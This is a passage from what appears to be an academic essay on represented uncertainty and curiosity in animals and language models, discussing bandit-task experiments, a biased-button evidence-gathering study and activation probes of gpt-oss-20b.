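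Proust asks whether Carruthers's curious animal detects only that it doesn't know something, or compares its uncertainty with a threshold. If it makes that comparison, she argues, his theory differs from procedural metacognition mainly in terminology. Carruthers had objected that this use of "metacognition" makes the term trivial, since the systems that control movement also predict and correct their own errors. Proust replies that such corrections are automatic, whereas feelings of doubt are conscious and an animal can choose whether to act on them. Her reply makes metacognition depend on conscious feelings, which are hard to establish from how an animal searches.

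### A signal of ignorance

Carruthers has since moved closer to Proust's position, arguing in 2018 that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal representing its ignorance. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a later paper, illustrates how this might work using a chimpanzee who hears the second-ranking male threaten the top male. One group of neurons accumulates evidence that the top male will win, another accumulates evidence that the challenger will, and each group inhibits the other. If neither becomes active enough to settle the matter, the chimpanzee becomes curious and looks up. Her brain represents the two possible outcomes but not her ignorance of which will happen.

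But curiosity often begins almost immediately. If it depended on both groups failing, the brain would have to wait until some time limit had passed to detect the failure. In 2021 Carruthers therefore proposed another group of neurons that signals ignorance directly and competes with the others. Researchers had already used a similar model to explain how people quickly decide that a string of letters is not a word.

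Such a signal represents ignorance, so the start of curiosity is metacognitive even by Carruthers's own definition. He considers this harmless because the signal doesn't require self-awareness or even the simplest model of a mind. By 2022 he described the signal's content as simply *unknown*.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* keeps this signal but not the question. A simple question is either answered or not, yet a young rat in a new maze loses interest gradually as it learns its way around. On the motoric theory, a graded signal of ignorance produces urges to approach, sniff or watch, and both the signal and the urges weaken as the rat learns. The theory doesn't require any part of the rat's brain to represent the question of what is around it, even though someone could describe the rat as asking that.

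Animals could therefore represent uncertainty even if they lack metacognition. Carruthers and Williams still think that a searching animal has an open question about the world. The motoric theory has no explicit question, but its signal comes closer to represented uncertainty as defined here, because it varies in strength, weakens as the animal learns and drives the search. However, the signal may indicate only that the animal is ignorant, not what it has to find out. Response competition and learned cues are more serious challenges to the claim that animals represent uncertainty, since they could explain a search without any state that registers how open a question is.

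### Six tests

One result rarely rules out every rival explanation, because two of the rivals may work together, as response competition and pleasure might when an ape looks for a grape. The evidence is stronger when a search passes several tests that count against different rivals. Six such tests follow from the experiments and arguments above, and they apply to language-model agents as well as to animals. They can't show whether an agent also knows that it is uncertain, since it might search the same way whether or not it knew.

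- *Selectivity*: the agent seeks information when it lacks it, and not when it already has it.
- *Price sensitivity*: the agent searches less when searching costs more and more when a mistake would cost more, and a higher cost mainly eliminates the searches it needs least.
- *Targeting*: the agent looks for the particular fact it is missing, and chooses a source that can provide it.
- *Stopping*: the agent stops searching once it has enough evidence to settle the question, even if it got that evidence indirectly.
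- *Transfer*: the agent also searches appropriately in new settings, where it has had no chance to learn which response pays off.
- *Cue control*: the agent's searching still depends on what it lacks when experimenters keep the wording, the screen and other surface cues the same.

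## Language models choosing among buttons with unknown payoffs

In a bandit task, an agent chooses repeatedly among several options, often described as buttons. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Each button pays out with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the result of the button it presses. It can therefore learn about a button only by pressing it, which may mean giving up a better payoff from another button. By contrast, an ape that looks into a tube makes only a little effort and can then take the food.

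The agent tries to earn as much as possible in a set number of presses. Researchers usually measure its regret, which is how much less it can expect to earn than an agent that presses the best button every time. To keep regret low, the agent has to both explore, by pressing buttons to learn what they pay, and exploit, by pressing the button that looks best so far.

Bandit tasks are easy to give to a language model, because an experimenter can describe the whole task in text.

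### Three policies

Suppose button A has given a reward on 11 of 20 presses and button B on 1 of 2, so their average rewards are 0.55 and 0.50. A greedy agent always presses the button with the best average so far, so it presses A. It would also press A if B had given a reward on 100 of 200 presses, because its choice doesn't depend on how many presses each average is based on.

The upper confidence bound policy, or UCB, adds a bonus for buttons that the agent has rarely pressed. In a common version, each button's score is

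average payoff + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of presses of that button. After 22 presses, A has a bonus of about 0.56 and a score of 1.11, while B has a bonus of about 1.76 and a score of 2.26. The agent therefore presses B. If B went on paying half the time, the agent would press it about 15 more times before A had the higher score again. This is directed exploration, since the agent chooses B because it knows little about B.

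In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent keeps a probability distribution for each button over what its payoff probability might be. It draws one value at random from each distribution and presses the button with the highest draw. If the agent started by treating every payoff probability as equally likely, its distribution for A is now fairly narrow and its distribution for B is wide. B's draw is higher about 43% of the time, so the agent presses B with that probability. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the agent settles on one button.

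An agent that follows UCB or Thompson sampling needs some record of how little it knows about each button. In UCB this is a count of past presses, and in Thompson sampling it is the width of a distribution. Either would be represented uncertainty as defined here, because it changes with the evidence and guides the choice. An agent can also explore without any such record, for example by pressing a random button every tenth turn.

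The value of exploring depends on how many presses remain. With one press left, the agent should press A, because it could not use anything it learned about B. Under the same starting assumption as above, A is still better with two presses left, but with three left B becomes slightly better, with 1.65 expected payouts instead of 1.64, because the agent has two more presses in which to use a good result. So an agent that presses A may have no record of how little it knows about B, or it may have one and correctly ignore it.

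### GPT-3 in short and long games

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the horizon task, a psychological test that relies on this effect. Each game has two options. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the participant then makes either one or six free choices. In some games, the dictated choices show one option three times and the other only once. A participant who uses directed exploration should choose the less familiar option more often when six choices remain than when one remains. The participant knows equally little about that option in both cases, but the information is more useful in the longer game.

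People choose the less familiar option more often in longer games, an effect that *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) confirmed in data from 1,392 participants. The length of the game did not significantly change how often GPT-3 chose the less familiar option, and it strongly preferred the option it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz think this preference came partly from GPT-3's training to predict the next word, since a phrase that has just appeared several times in a text is likely to appear again. If so, the preference was a learned routine unrelated to payoffs.

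GPT-3 still had lower average regret than people, at 2.72 compared with 3.24. People did worse than GPT-3 at the start of the long games but improved more as they played. So an agent can earn a lot in a short game without directed exploration, and its earnings are weak evidence of whether it tracks what it doesn't know.

### Five buttons and a small difference

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in longer games, mostly of 100 presses, where failing to explore would eventually reduce the total reward. One of five coloured buttons gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time.

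They varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs:

- The options were either buttons to press or advertisements to show to users.
- The prompt was either neutral or contained a hint that the task called for exploration.
- The model saw either a full list of past results or a summary with the number of presses and the average payoff for each button.
- The model gave either a single choice or a probability for each option.
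- The model either answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

The most common problem was what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure, in which the model never chooses the best button again after some point in the game. This can happen to a greedy agent that starts by pressing each button once. The best button has a 40% chance of not paying on that first press, and there is about an 87% chance that at least one of the other four pays. In about 35% of games, therefore, the best button has an average of 0 while another button has an average above 0. That higher average can fall but can never return to 0, so the agent never goes back to the best button.

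With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in over 60% of twenty 500-press games. The table compares some results for 100 presses. Reward is scaled so that an agent's expected reward is 0 if it never presses the best button and 1 if it always does.

| | Median reward | Games in which the best button was never pressed in the second half | Choices of the button with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
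| Greedy policy | 0.40 | 48% | 100% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 62% |
| GPT-4, simplest prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, summary only | 0.60 | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 69% |

The GPT-4 results come from only ten games per prompt. They also show why the researchers did not rely on reward. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4's median reward was higher than UCB's because in some games it happened to settle on the best button early. In the games of 500 presses, it earned much less than UCB.

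Only the last configuration in the table succeeded. The researchers tested it again in 40 games of 200 presses, and it had suffix failures in 3% of them. Its choices looked most like Thompson sampling, even though GPT-4 was running at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so at 0 the exploration could not have come from randomness in its word choice. When the researchers replaced the summary with a full list of results, the failure rate rose to 12%. Two other configurations, in which GPT-4 gave a probability for each button instead of a single choice, avoided suffix failures but pressed all the buttons about equally often for the whole game.

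The successful configuration is weak evidence that GPT-4 kept track of its own uncertainty. The summary listed how often the model had pressed each button, and UCB needs no other information to compute its bonus. The hint was also strong, since the prompt opened with "You are a bandit algorithm", which may have led GPT-4 to imitate the algorithms described in its training text.

The counts were not enough by themselves. With the summary alone, GPT-4 made the greedy choice 99% of the time, although the prompt showed which buttons it had barely tried. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also describe work by Park and colleagues, who got GPT-4 and GPT-4o to succeed with the same five buttons by asking for reasoning and reweighting the past results before showing them to the model. Without the reweighting, the models failed again.

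### Too greedy or too uniform?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried to find out whether the models in the failed games were too greedy or spread their presses too evenly. They gave GPT-3.5 and the standard algorithms histories of 30 presses and asked each for one next choice. They recorded how often each chose the button with the best average and how often it chose the button with the fewest presses.

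The answers depended heavily on where the histories came from. UCB chose the least-pressed button 46% of the time when the earlier presses were random, but only 9% of the time when UCB had made them. In the second case, it had already tried the neglected buttons, so there was less reason to go back to them. GPT-3.5 with the simplest prompt chose the least-pressed button between 24% and 30% of the time, within the range for the standard algorithms, yet it failed in full games.

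There is no single correct rate of exploration to compare a model with. One press can be both greedy and exploratory if the least-pressed button has the best average. A suffix failure results from many consecutive choices, each of which may look reasonable given the results so far.

The failures also don't show that the models had no representation of uncertainty. In a bandit task, reward and information compete, because pressing a little-known button usually means giving up a press of the one that looks best. A model might represent its uncertainty about a button and still undervalue the information it could get by pressing it. The same problem applies to the pigeons that declined to look at the sample, because looking delayed their food. Experimenters can avoid this problem by letting the agent sample the buttons without earning rewards, so that it can gain only information.

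A model may also fail for more mundane reasons. It must write its choice as text, and *DORA Explorer* (2026) notes that malformed answers and random variation in the output can affect the result, a problem standard algorithms don't have. The model may also lose track of the payoffs from each button.

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested this last possibility by separating exploration from exploitation. To test exploitation, they gave models a list of past results for five buttons, with the same number of results for each, and asked which button had the best average. GPT-5-mini was right every time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and tended to do worse when the list was longer or the top two averages were closer.

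Some of GPT-4's failures in the full game were therefore probably failures to add up the results, which also helps explain why a summary improved its choices. A model that can't work out averages from a long list may also be unable to tell which averages rest on little evidence. GPT-5-mini's perfect score shows that it can work out the averages in simple bandits. It doesn't show whether the model would explore, because the lists contained equal evidence about every button.

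Harris and Slivkins tested a different kind of exploration. They asked models to propose a few promising options from a very large set, such as choosing from 1,682 films ten that a particular user might like. A standard UCB algorithm then tried out the proposed films. Its average payoff was higher with the models' lists than with random lists. The models had useful knowledge about films, but UCB alone tracked what was still unknown. The experiment did not test whether a model would choose a film because its information about the user's likely rating was limited.

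### Uncertainty written out as text

Engineers can also make a model's uncertainty explicit. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built an agent that carries out a form of Thompson sampling in words. The agent uses a language model to write and update a description of what it knows and how uncertain it is, to propose one plausible account of how the world works based on that description, and to act as if that account were true.

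Arumugam and Griffiths tested the agent on the same five buttons, with GPT-4o in all three roles. The starting description was a plain-language statement that every payoff probability was equally likely for each button. Without further instruction, GPT-4o in the first role kept a count of each button's successes and failures.

The second role was less reliable. At a temperature of 1 or below, it often proposed that the button with the most successes so far was the best. The agent then behaved much like a greedy one, even though it had written down how little it knew about the other buttons. At a temperature of 1.2, the proposals varied more, and the agent had lower regret over 100 presses than ordinary Thompson sampling, though it played only twenty games in that comparison. The results also show that a correct written record of uncertainty does not lead to exploration unless something makes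 the agent act on it.

The same design worked in tasks that ordinary Thompson sampling can't easily handle. In one, the agent had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits, with 720 possible codes. After each digit, it learned whether the digit was in the right place, elsewhere in the code or not in the code. The agent explored the possible codes more effectively than several other language-model agents, although none of its prompts told it to explore. In the word game Wordle, the design with GPT-4o did about as well as the best competing agent with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

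This agent records its uncertainty in readable text and uses it to make choices, but Arumugam and Griffiths designed it to keep that record. Their results show that language models can carry out the steps of Thompson sampling, but not whether a model would keep such a record without being asked.

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's uncertainty from the spread of its predictions. The method asks the model several times to predict each option's payoff, then scores the option by the average prediction plus the spread, much as UCB adds a bonus to an average payoff. This makes the method more likely to try an option when the model's predictions for it vary widely.

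The spread may partly reflect how uncertain the model is about the option, but as Berdica and colleagues point out, it also includes the randomness of generating text. A formula outside the model sets how much to explore, so the system acts on the uncertainty without the model choosing anything. In the other experiments, by contrast, a model might hold information about its uncertainty and not act on it. A more direct test is to alter a bandit agent's activations and see whether it explores more.

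### Names, signs and wording

Renaming the buttons in a bandit task does not change its mathematics. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026) tested whether it changes how models explore. Each game had three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. In the simplest version, each option's payoff was fixed, so one try was enough to learn it.

The options' names were sometimes random strings such as "f4tjo5" and sometimes words that suggested a ranking, such as *Highest*, *Intermediate* and *Lowest*. The ranking could be helpful or misleading, and when it was misleading, the worst option was named *Highest*. The researchers based the prompt on the one that had worked for GPT-4 and kept its summary of past results. The table shows regret when they described the options as fields to farm. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best field, and 1 means always choosing the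 worst.

| | Random strings | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

UCB, which doesn't use the names, had a regret of 0.15. With random strings as names, Qwen and Gemini did equally well. With ranks as names, Qwen and OLMo mostly stayed with the field called *Highest*, which worked well when the name was accurate and very badly when it wasn't. Gemini explored in nearly the same way whatever the names were, except when it had to recommend clothes and the names drew on general knowledge about clothing. Misleading names then raised its regret to 0.56.

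Qwen and OLMo appear to fail the test of cue control, but they may have acted sensibly on excessive certainty created by the names. Someone who trusts that a field called *Highest* has the highest yield has little reason to try the others, and a yield of 25 does not prove the name wrong if all the yields might be low. When the researchers added a warning that the names might be misleading, exploration tended to increase only slightly, so the models at least gave the names too much weight. Exploration increased much more when the prompt also told the models to explore.

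The researchers had each model start with the option that had the most favourable name, and they set that option's payoff to a value between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch to another option if the payoff was below zero. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing task with names based on general knowledge.

A payoff of −1 leaves a model just as uncertain about the other options as a payoff of 1, so this uncertainty can't explain why the models explored more after −1. Austin and colleagues suggest that models compare payoffs with a scale learned from their training text, in which rewards are usually positive. A negative payoff may then be treated as a sign that a better option is available. If so, the models explored more because the first payoff was low on this scale, and counting their switches would overstate the role of uncertainty. The researchers ran only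 ten games per condition in their main experiments and twenty in the one on payoff values, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

Small changes to the instructions can have similar effects. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told older models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to maximise reward either "by pulling the arm" most likely to succeed or "by finding out which arm" that was. The models explored more efficiently with the second wording, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret. With the first, they often settled early on a worse option. In games with two options, GPT-4 with a suitable prompt was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the gap between the options was at least 0.4, but it still struggled with a gap of 0.2.

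The words "finding out" may have triggered a routine of trying everything. Alternatively, the model may have inferred from them that information was worth having, which is a good reason to explore more. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to check whether the extra presses went to the buttons with the least evidence and stopped once the best button was clear.

### Reasoning models

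Models that reason at length before answering do show directed exploration. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that reasoning increased it in two bandit tasks. The models reached human levels when payoffs stayed the same throughout the game, but not when payoffs changed over time, which made old results less reliable and gave an agent reason to retry options. The first result is the opposite of the finding for GPT-3. The second suggests that the models kept better track of how rarely they had tried an option than of how old their information about it was.

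Models do worse in searches that look less like a standard bandit. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the best solution in three kinds of hidden landscape. In the first, the model asked for the height of a curve at points of its choice, and the highest peak was very narrow. In the second, it explored a branching tree in which some branches gave high rewards at first and then hardly improved. In the third, it looked for settings of true-or-false variables that satisfied as many hidden conditions as possible.

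With 36 queries, GPT-5 without extended reasoning reached 85% of the best possible score on the curve, 58% on the tree and 68% on the hidden conditions. Programs of a few lines reached 94%, 94% and 77%. Extended reasoning did not help GPT-5-mini, whose score on the curve fell from 85% to 61%. JafariRaviz and colleagues did not test the full GPT-5 with extended reasoning.

In the examples that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined in detail, from the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B, the model often found a fairly good solution early and spent most of its remaining queries close to it. Dividing the queries among several separate runs and keeping the best result consistently improved the models' scores, even though they proved that this can't improve on the best possible single run in these tasks. It probably helped because the models were committing too soon, and a fresh run has no early success to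 return to.

Simple bandits, by contrast, are no longer very hard for language models. GPT-5-mini reads long lists of results without error, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, usually matches UCB when given a summary of past results. Several stronger models have appeared since, so the failures on the three search tasks are not a limit of current models.

Success on a simple bandit has also become harder to interpret, because language models are now very good at bandit theory. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) presents a proof, produced by an early version of GPT-5.6, that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many wrong choices on average as any other policy. A model this good at the theory can recognise a row of buttons as a bandit task and apply a memorised formula. Developers can also train models directly to imitate algorithms such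 as Thompson sampling.

A model that recalls UCB's formula and works out the bonus in its reasoning is not just following a fixed habit, because the bonus shrinks as evidence comes in and affects which button the model presses. But the model may do this only when it recognises the task. OLMo explored when Austin and colleagues told it that it was playing a bandit game, but hardly explored when they described the options as fields or clothes. When the options had random strings as names, its regret was 0.29 in the bandit version and 0.47 in each of the others, although the payoffs were the same. OLMo knew just as little about the options in the other versions, but it had no reason to think of the algorithm.

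## Gathering evidence to find the biased button

In a bandit task, gathering information competes with earning rewards. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that removes this conflict. There are four buttons, A to D, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. The agent presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the button it thinks is biased. It gains 100 points if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong. The colours earn no points, so the only reason to press a button is to learn from it.

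In each round, each button has a 50% chance of being blocked, and if all four would be blocked, one opens at random. An agent therefore can't follow a fixed plan, such as pressing each button in turn. It has to choose among the available buttons, which may not include its favourite, so it needs some idea of how likely each of the four is to be the biased one. Blocking also limits how much a good choice can achieve, because in 31% of rounds only one button is available.

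### How each colour changes the probabilities

Each button starts with a probability of 0.25 of being the biased one. Suppose the agent presses A and sees red. Bayes' rule multiplies A's probability by 0.9 and each of the others by 0.5, which gives 0.225 for A and 0.125 for each of the rest. Dividing by the total for all four buttons, 0.6, gives 0.375 for A and about 0.21 for each of the others. A second red on A raises its probability to about 0.52. If the first press had shown green, A's probability would have fallen to 0.0625.

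A green from button A is stronger evidence against A being the biased button than a red is for it. Each red multiplies the odds of A against any other button by 1.8, while each green divides them by five. After two reds and a green, the probability that A is biased is about 0.18, lower than at the start.

One press can therefore change which button is most likely to be biased. After round 10 of a game that Guiomar and colleagues print in full, C had shown five reds and one green, and A had shown one red. The probability of being the biased button was 0.62 for C and 0.29 for A. In round 11, C showed another green, which lowered its probability to 0.24 and raised A's to 0.58, although nobody had pressed A again.

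The same arithmetic shows which button to press. Suppose the agent has seen one red on A and has one press left, which it can use on any button. If it presses A again and then names the likeliest button, it will be right 44% of the time. If it presses B, it will be right 37.5% of the time, which is no better than naming A without another press. Even a red on B would only make B as likely as A, so pressing B can't improve the answer. But if A had shown green, pressing A again wouldn't help, and the agent should try a different button.

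Guiomar and colleagues worked backwards from the last round to find the best policy for every possible history. With these settings, an agent does as well as possible by pressing whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one.

### Two ways to lose

The best policy identifies the right button in 67.8% of games on average, ranging from 41.7% with two rounds to 83.4% with fifteen. An agent can do worse because it gathered poor evidence or drew the wrong conclusion. To separate these causes, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have been right using the evidence the agent had gathered. The agent's sampling loss is the difference in accuracy between the best policy and this perfect reasoner, and its inference loss is the difference between the perfect reasoner and the agent itself.

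Forty-six people played 100 games each. A perfect reasoner given the same evidence would have been right in about 66.5% of games, and the people were right in about 61%. Their button choices were nearly optimal, and most of their shortfall came from how they drew conclusions from the evidence.

The researchers tested eight language models twice, once with little reasoning and once with extended reasoning. The table shows three of them, with losses in percentage points.

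| | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5, little reasoning | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini, little reasoning | 7.9 | 11.4 | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini, extended reasoning | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, little reasoning | 7.4 | 22.8 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61% |
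| Average of all eight, extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 | 60% |

On average, extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points and sampling loss by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, the models won about as many games as people did, but they lost more points in gathering evidence than in using it.

The two reductions are not directly comparable, because poor sampling lowers performance less than poor inference does. Even random presses produce some evidence, whereas an agent that names a random button is right only a quarter of the time. But extended reasoning also removed a larger proportion of the inference loss, almost four fifths, compared with little more than a third of the sampling loss.

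With extended reasoning, the models' answers depended on the evidence. Their win rate was 40 percentage points higher in fifteen-round games than in two-round games, close to the gain of about 42 points under the best policy. Among the models that had to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word), only one gained more than five points.

Some of the sampling loss may have come from models naming blocked buttons, which gave them no evidence that round. People used a screen that did not let them select a blocked button. This can't explain all of the loss, because GPT-5 with extended reasoning almost never chose a blocked button and still lost 6.4 points. The researchers also scored each valid press by dividing the probability of the button pressed by that of the most likely available button, so a perfect press scores 1. The models averaged 0.67 with little reasoning and 0.75 with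 extended reasoning.

In round 9 of the printed game, the player could press C, with a probability of 0.49, or D, with a probability of 0.05. The player pressed D, a very poor choice that scores about 0.1.

Sampling loss varied a good deal between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning had a loss of 2.8 points, not significantly more than people's. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed since.

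### Memory and decisiveness

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to each player's choices, with one parameter for memory. At 0, every result counts equally. Above 0, older results count less, and below 0, the earliest results far outweigh later ones. People had a value of 0.08, so in a fifteen-round game the first result counted about a third as much as the last.

With little reasoning, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had a value of −2.3, so its second result counted a tenth as much as its first. With extended reasoning, the value was −0.05, close to even weighting, though the fifteenth result still counted about half as much as the first.

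Another parameter describes how decisively the player turns beliefs into a final answer. At a value of 1, the player names each button with a frequency equal to the probability it assigns that button. If it assigns A a probability of 0.52, it names A 52% of the time, although naming A every time would win more games. At a value of 2, it names A about 78% of the time. People had a value of 1.7, and the models with extended reasoning had values between 1.6 and 2.1. Across all the models, this parameter accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss.

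A similar parameter describes how strongly beliefs guide the presses, and people and models differ most on this one. Suppose all four buttons are available in the last round and A is at 0.52. The best policy is to always press A, but according to the fitted values, people would press it about 72% of the time and the average model with extended reasoning about 41%.

These figures leave out two habits that the description treats separately, repeating the last press and favouring particular letters. Some models had strong letter preferences. When the evidence favoured neither button, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning was over five times as likely to press A as D. It was responding to a surface cue, even though it otherwise used the evidence well.

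The description predicts each player's choices better than the player's overall habits do, but that doesn't mean a model computes anything like these parameters. The description also doesn't fully account for sampling. Across the models, sampling loss depended more on memory than on how strongly beliefs guided the presses, so some models probably pressed the wrong buttons because they hadn't retained the evidence.

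### What gpt-oss-20b wrote

Guiomar and colleagues quote what gpt-oss-20b wrote before its final answer in the game where C's second green reversed the probabilities. With little reasoning, the model noted that C had shown red twice and answered C, although C had by then shown seven results, two of them green. This is consistent with the fitted memory value, which gives nearly all the weight to the first results.

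With extended reasoning, the model counted the results for every button and correctly answered A. But it chose A by comparing the share of reds, which was three out of four for A and five out of seven for C. That rule can give a badly wrong answer. For example, a button with one red from one press has a higher share than one with nine reds from ten, but the second is about 22 times as likely to be the biased one.

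The model also wrote that four results for A were few, and it calculated how often an unbiased button would do as well by chance. It then went back to comparing shares, so its answer did not depend on the uncertainty it had described. A low inference loss does not show that a model follows Bayes' rule, because a cruder rule often picks the same button.

### What its activations show

The researchers then recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations in 50 games at each level of reasoning. They trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict its choice in each round from those activations. The probes explained over 80% of the variation in choices in games not used in training. Probes trained at one level of reasoning failed at the other.

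They also followed the activations through one game in which the button most likely to be biased changed from C to A around round 11. For each button, they averaged the activations from rounds in which the model chose it, and checked which average was closest to the activations in each round. With extended reasoning, the activations moved away from C's average in round 12, passed briefly near B's and stayed near A's from round 14. With little reasoning, they stayed near C's throughout. Both patterns match what the fitted memory values predict.

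This is modest evidence of represented uncertainty. The probes recover which button the model chooses, but not the probability it assigns to that button being the biased one. A model might choose C whether that probability is 0.4 or 0.9. The match with the fitted memory comes from one game. Guiomar and colleagues point out that the result is also correlational, because they did not alter the activations to see whether the choices changed.

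Another reason for caution is that the recordings come from the last five tokens of the model's reasoning, where it may already have written the letter of its choice. The analysis of the single game also uses a layer near the start of the network, where activations still largely reflect the words themselves. The probes' failure to transfer between levels of reasoning is evidence against a simple shared code for the letters, but they could also fail to transfer if the two kinds of reasoning end in different wording.

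Okcu and colleagues guarded against this problem when they tracked how gpt-oss-20b came to prefer one move over another in their grid worlds. They repeated the analysis using only the text before the model first named a move, and the preference grew in nearly the same way. Their work also shows why probes aren't enough. When they added a direction linked to a particular move to the model's activations, the model produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they added a random direction.

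*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) comes closer to finding beliefs. The researchers gave models sequences produced by a process with a hidden state. From the models' activations, they recovered the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to that state. The activations often contained more information for predicting the sequence than the models' outputs reflected. But the models only had to continue the sequences, so the experiment does not show whether such beliefs would guide a search.

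### Good beliefs and poor samples

If a model gathers evidence badly but answers almost perfectly from the evidence it has, it seems to have good beliefs that it does not use when choosing which button to press. Guiomar and colleagues conclude that current models do not reliably turn their beliefs into informative actions.

A model might also press poorly because it has not yet formed beliefs about which button is biased. Earlier prompts ask only which button it chooses, so it might not work out the probabilities until the last prompt asks which button was biased. Lack of effort would not explain the poor presses, because with extended reasoning gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer.

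Asking a model for its probabilities after every press would help show whether it fails to form good beliefs or fails to use them. In two other tasks, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models' probabilities with exact Bayesian ones as results came in. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities were far off after only a few experiments. Reasoning made them more accurate and brought the models' final success much closer to that of the exact calculation. So reasoning models can keep reasonably good beliefs during a search, which makes it more plausible that the models in the button task had such beliefs and failed to use them.

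Okcu and colleagues found a few clear cases of this kind of failure. In three of them, gpt-oss-20b moved into a wall in one run but correctly reported in a separate run, given the same information, that the wall blocked the way. The reports show that the model could infer this from the information, but they don't show that it had done so when it moved.

Models also choose evidence poorly in other tasks. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on games where they had to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples and learning whether each one fitted. Reasoning models generally tested their hypotheses better than the others, but none came close to the best possible performance.

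### Pressing the favourite

Directed exploration often helps in a bandit task but can be a mistake here. When the player in the printed game pressed D in round 9, D had been pressed only once before and C five times. The press was a poor choice because D's single result had been green, though it would look like good exploration in a bandit task. A model that had learned to try neglected options would therefore have a high sampling loss. The task measures whether an agent's beliefs guide its presses, not whether it prefers the options it knows least about.

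Habit may also contribute to people's low sampling loss. *Approach-Induced Biases in Human Information Sampling* (Hunt, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) analysed a card game that 32,445 people played on their phones. Players paid to turn over cards before choosing between two rows. The goal was to choose the row whose cards had the larger product in some games and the smaller product in others. In both versions, it was usually more informative to explore the row with the higher visible card. But when players wanted the smaller product, they tended to explore the row with the lower card, which was the row they were likely to choose.

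Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022), in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, found something similar when people judged which of two patches contained more dots. Given time to look again, people spent longer on the patch they had already chosen, especially if they were confident, even though they needed to see both patches equally well to compare them.

Exploring the favourite was a bias in those experiments, but it is the best policy in the four-button task. People may therefore have sampled well because a common habit happened to suit the task, and the models may have done worse because they lacked that habit.

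The number of buttons could help distinguish habit from calculation. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (Cohen and Zhao, 2014) studies searches for one unusual source among several. Its rule compares how quickly a searcher can confirm the unusual source with how quickly it can rule out all the others. With the probabilities used here, pressing the biased button gives on average 0.37 units of evidence (in natural logarithms) that it is biased. Pressing an unbiased button gives on average 0.51 units of evidence that it is not, but the searcher has to rule out three unbiased buttons, which leaves 0.17 units for each, so it is better to press the button that seems most likely to be biased.

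With two buttons, the agent has only one to rule out, and 0.51 is more than 0.37, so in a long search it should press the button it thinks is *not* biased. This switch would distinguish an agent that works out the value of each press from one that presses its favourite out of habit. The rule applies to searches that continue until mistakes are rare, so a game of two or three rounds would not be a fair test.

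An agent could play perfectly with four buttons without registering how uncertain it is which one is biased. It could keep a score for each button, adding 0.59 for every red and subtracting 1.61 for every green, then always press the available button with the highest score and name the highest-scoring button at the end. The gap between the top two scores would measure how settled the question was, but the agent would never need to use it, because presses carry no penalty and the number of rounds is fixed.

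In Cohen and Zhao's version, each observation carries a penalty and the searcher decides when to stop. Their policy stops once the highest score is far enough ahead of the second highest, and the required lead is larger when the penalty is smaller. An agent in that position has to use the gap between the scores, and would have a reason to track how uncertain it still is.

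## Searching the web or answering from memory

A language model's training text ends at some date, so the model can't have learned from it about anything later. If the model can also search the web, it is much like an ape in front of two tubes. A question about a famous treaty corresponds to a trial in which the ape watched the food go in, and a question about last week's news corresponds to one in which a screen blocked its view.

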